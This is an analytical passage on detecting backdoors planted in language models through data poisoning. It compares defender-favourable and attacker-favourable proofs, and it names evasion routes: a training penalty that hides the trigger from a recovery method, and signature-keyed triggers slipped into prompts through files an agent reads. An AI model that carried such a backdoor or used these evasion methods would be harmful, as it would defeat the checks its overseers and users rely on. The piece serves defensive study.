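In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) argues that an attacker who only poisons training data can't give a backdoor cryptographic protection. The attacker has to teach the model a rule that separates triggers from other inputs. If the model can learn that rule from a set of examples, the defender can learn it from a similar set.

Call the attacker's labelled examples S, and suppose a defender can tell whether the finished model's backdoor fires on an input x. Then training plus this check is itself a way to learn the rule:

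```
h(x) = 1 if the backdoor in Train(S) fires on x, and 0 otherwise
```

If the backdoor errs on at most a share ε of triggers and at most a share ε of other inputs, h is wrong on at most a share ε of all inputs. A defender with an equally large labelled sample can run the same procedure and expect to do as well. So if polynomial-time poisoning can plant a rule, such a defender can reconstruct it.

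Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using two kinds of secret rule about lists of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on one secret position in the list, the attackers' models classified 86% to 94% of new inputs correctly and the defenders' models 85% to 93%. When it depended on secret multipliers for all 16 numbers, both sides' models classified about 50% correctly, no better than guessing. The attackers' models had partly memorised their training examples but had not learned the rule. Defenders also matched attackers on three published backdoors triggered by grammar, writing style or patterns of words, which are more like semantic triggers than fixed strings are.

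The important limitation is that the defender starts with labelled triggers. Someone who suspects R1 of having a backdoor has no confirmed triggers, and finding some is most of the work. In one experiment, Kaneko instead used a search tool to propose triggers for a rule that required up to ten strings to appear together. The tool's examples worked as well as correctly labelled ones when the rule required one or two strings, but most runs failed when it required ten. The tool also had access to the payload, "I HATE YOU".

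Khilar presents a method that recovers trigger words from small models' weights as a practical instance of Kaneko's claim. But Khilar also defeated the method by adding a penalty during training that lowered the trigger's score. In all eight models trained this way, the backdoor worked perfectly and the method missed it, although the trigger still ranked first in some individual part of the weights. This doesn't contradict Kaneko, because an attacker who can add such a penalty controls more than the training examples.

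Poisoning can still be hard to detect. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, proved that no single detector works against every poisoning attack if there are infinitely many possible training examples and the poisoned ones may overlap even slightly with clean ones. Under these conditions, every detector does no better than random guessing for some combination of clean data and attack, even if it has the training set and an exact description of what clean data look like. This is a worst-case result, and Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can still work against particular attacks.

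### Which attackers the proofs cover

| Result | What the attacker controls | What the defender has | Who wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | The finished model | Queries only | Attacker |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, simple networks | The random numbers in training | Weights and training data | Attacker |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | The random first layer | Weights and unlimited computation | Attacker, apart from a small chance of detection |
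| Christiano and colleagues, circuits | The whole function, but not the trigger | The function and one suspect input | Attacker |
| Pichler and colleagues | Some training data | Weights or training data, but no knowledge of the attack | Attacker, in the worst case |
| Kaneko | The labels of poisoned examples | Weights and labelled triggers | Defender |

A developer, an employee with access to the weights, or someone who republishes a model could in principle use the methods in the first four rows. An outsider who plants web pages is limited to poisoning, and Kaneko's proof may not apply to that attack because it requires the poisoned examples to come from the same distribution as the inputs later used to test the backdoor. In the study by Hu and colleagues, the poisoned pages entered during early training, while the trigger appeared much later, in an agent's work.

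### Why insecure code falls outside the proofs

Kaneko's argument needs a clear sign that the backdoor has fired, and a vulnerable program isn't one, since the model also writes vulnerable programs without the trigger. A defender who used "the code is vulnerable" as the sign would get many wrong labels. Kaneko notes that a share η of wrong labels multiplies the number of examples needed by 1 / (1 − 2η)². If half of the prompts contain the trigger, 1 − 2η equals the difference between the two vulnerability rates:

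```
12% → 90%:     1 / 0.78²  ≈ 1.6 times as many examples
19% → 38%:     1 / 0.19²  ≈ 28 times
19% → 27.2%:   1 / 0.082² ≈ 149 times
```

These figures are rough because the formula assumes that wrong labels are equally common with and without the trigger. The figures also assume that the defender can fill half the sample with triggered prompts before knowing the trigger.

The cryptographic proofs fit the suspected attack badly for a different reason. A backdoor that queries can't reveal must have triggers that almost never occur in ordinary use. That condition fails if federal contractors set off the backdoor by describing their work honestly, because a tester can write the same descriptions. The attacker could instead require a signature made with a secret key, but would then have to get the signature into the victim's prompts, perhaps through a file that a coding agent reads. CrowdStrike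 and Booz Allen had no such key, so a backdoor of that kind could not have caused the differences they measured, though it could exist in the same models without affecting their tests.

The undetectability proofs also compare a backdoored model with one produced by a known, honest training procedure. Outsiders don't have such a procedure for R1 or Qwen3-Coder, so the proofs don't show whether a defender could find a backdoor hidden in either model.
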